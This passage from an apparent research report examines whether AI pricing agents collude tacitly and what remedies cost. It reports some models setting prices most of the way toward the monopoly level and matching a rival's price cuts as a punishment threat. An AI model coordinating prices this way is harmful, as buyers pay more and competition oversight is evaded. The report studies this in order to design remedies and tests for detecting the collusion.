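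When a firm matches a rival's price cut, buyers immediately pay less. But a rival that knows the firm will match every cut has less reason to make one, as with the price-matching guarantees in Engel's data. Matching a cut can therefore lower prices at first and also be part of a threat that discourages further cuts over the following year.

The size of the response is a partial test. A response larger than current profit can explain, such as GPT-5.2's full matching of forced price cuts, is suspicious. But if the goods are nearly identical, even an ordinary competitor has to match the whole cut to keep its customers, so investigators would need to know how readily buyers switch.

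They could also check what happens when the rival doesn't return to its old price. A competitor should keep its price low for as long as that is profitable, while a seller using Abreu's short, harsh price war would undercut the rival and accept a loss. Telling the two apart takes more than one response, so the rule is easier to test in a simulation than to enforce in a real market.

### Whether harmless cooperation survives

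Lu and colleagues come closest to measuring a remedy's effect on both collusion and harmless cooperation. Besides setting prices, their agents played one-off dilemmas in which the second player could respond to the first. Calculated from the published rates, the reciprocity score as second player is 0.96 for the original GPT-4o and 0.83 for the moral version.

The drop comes entirely from one of the six payoff tables. In that game, the players would earn more on average by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating, so it doesn't meet the usual definition of a prisoner's dilemma. In the other five, the moral version always answered cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, for a perfect score of 1. Under the profit prompt, the moral version set prices 37 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, compared with 81 per cent for the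 original model.

An agent can therefore become less collusive without losing its reciprocity in a dilemma. It can also lack that reciprocity and still set collusive prices. The self-interested version never cooperated as second player, so its score was 0, but its prices were still 56 per cent of the way to the monopoly level.

The evidence is limited to three pricing runs per prompt and a dilemma of the same type the agents had trained on. Each dilemma lasted one round, so the results also can't show whether the moral version would forgive a partner or resist one who kept exploiting it. As a side effect of the training, the moral version accepted only 49 per cent of unequal offers in a bargaining game, compared with 92 per cent for the original model, although both players earned less after a rejection.

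The experiments on anti-collusion prompts, fines, damages and extra sellers tested agents only in markets. Each remedy's likely effect on other tasks depends on what it changes. Fines and damages leave the model unchanged, so they should affect other tasks only if the agent carries its notes from one job to another. Retraining changes the model everywhere it is used.

The effect of an instruction against coordination depends on how widely a company applies it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested an instruction not to coordinate strategies with other firms, which is reasonable in a pricing agent's prompt. But if a company gave it to all its agents, one that arranged shared deliveries or joint safety checks might stop cooperating with partners who had done nothing wrong.

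Researchers could test for this with two repeated dilemmas, one with no outsiders and one in which mutual cooperation makes outsiders lose points. A successful remedy would leave retaliation and forgiveness unchanged in the first game and make the agent stop enforcing cooperation in the second. An agent that stopped retaliating in both would be safer for buyers but easier for everyone else to exploit.
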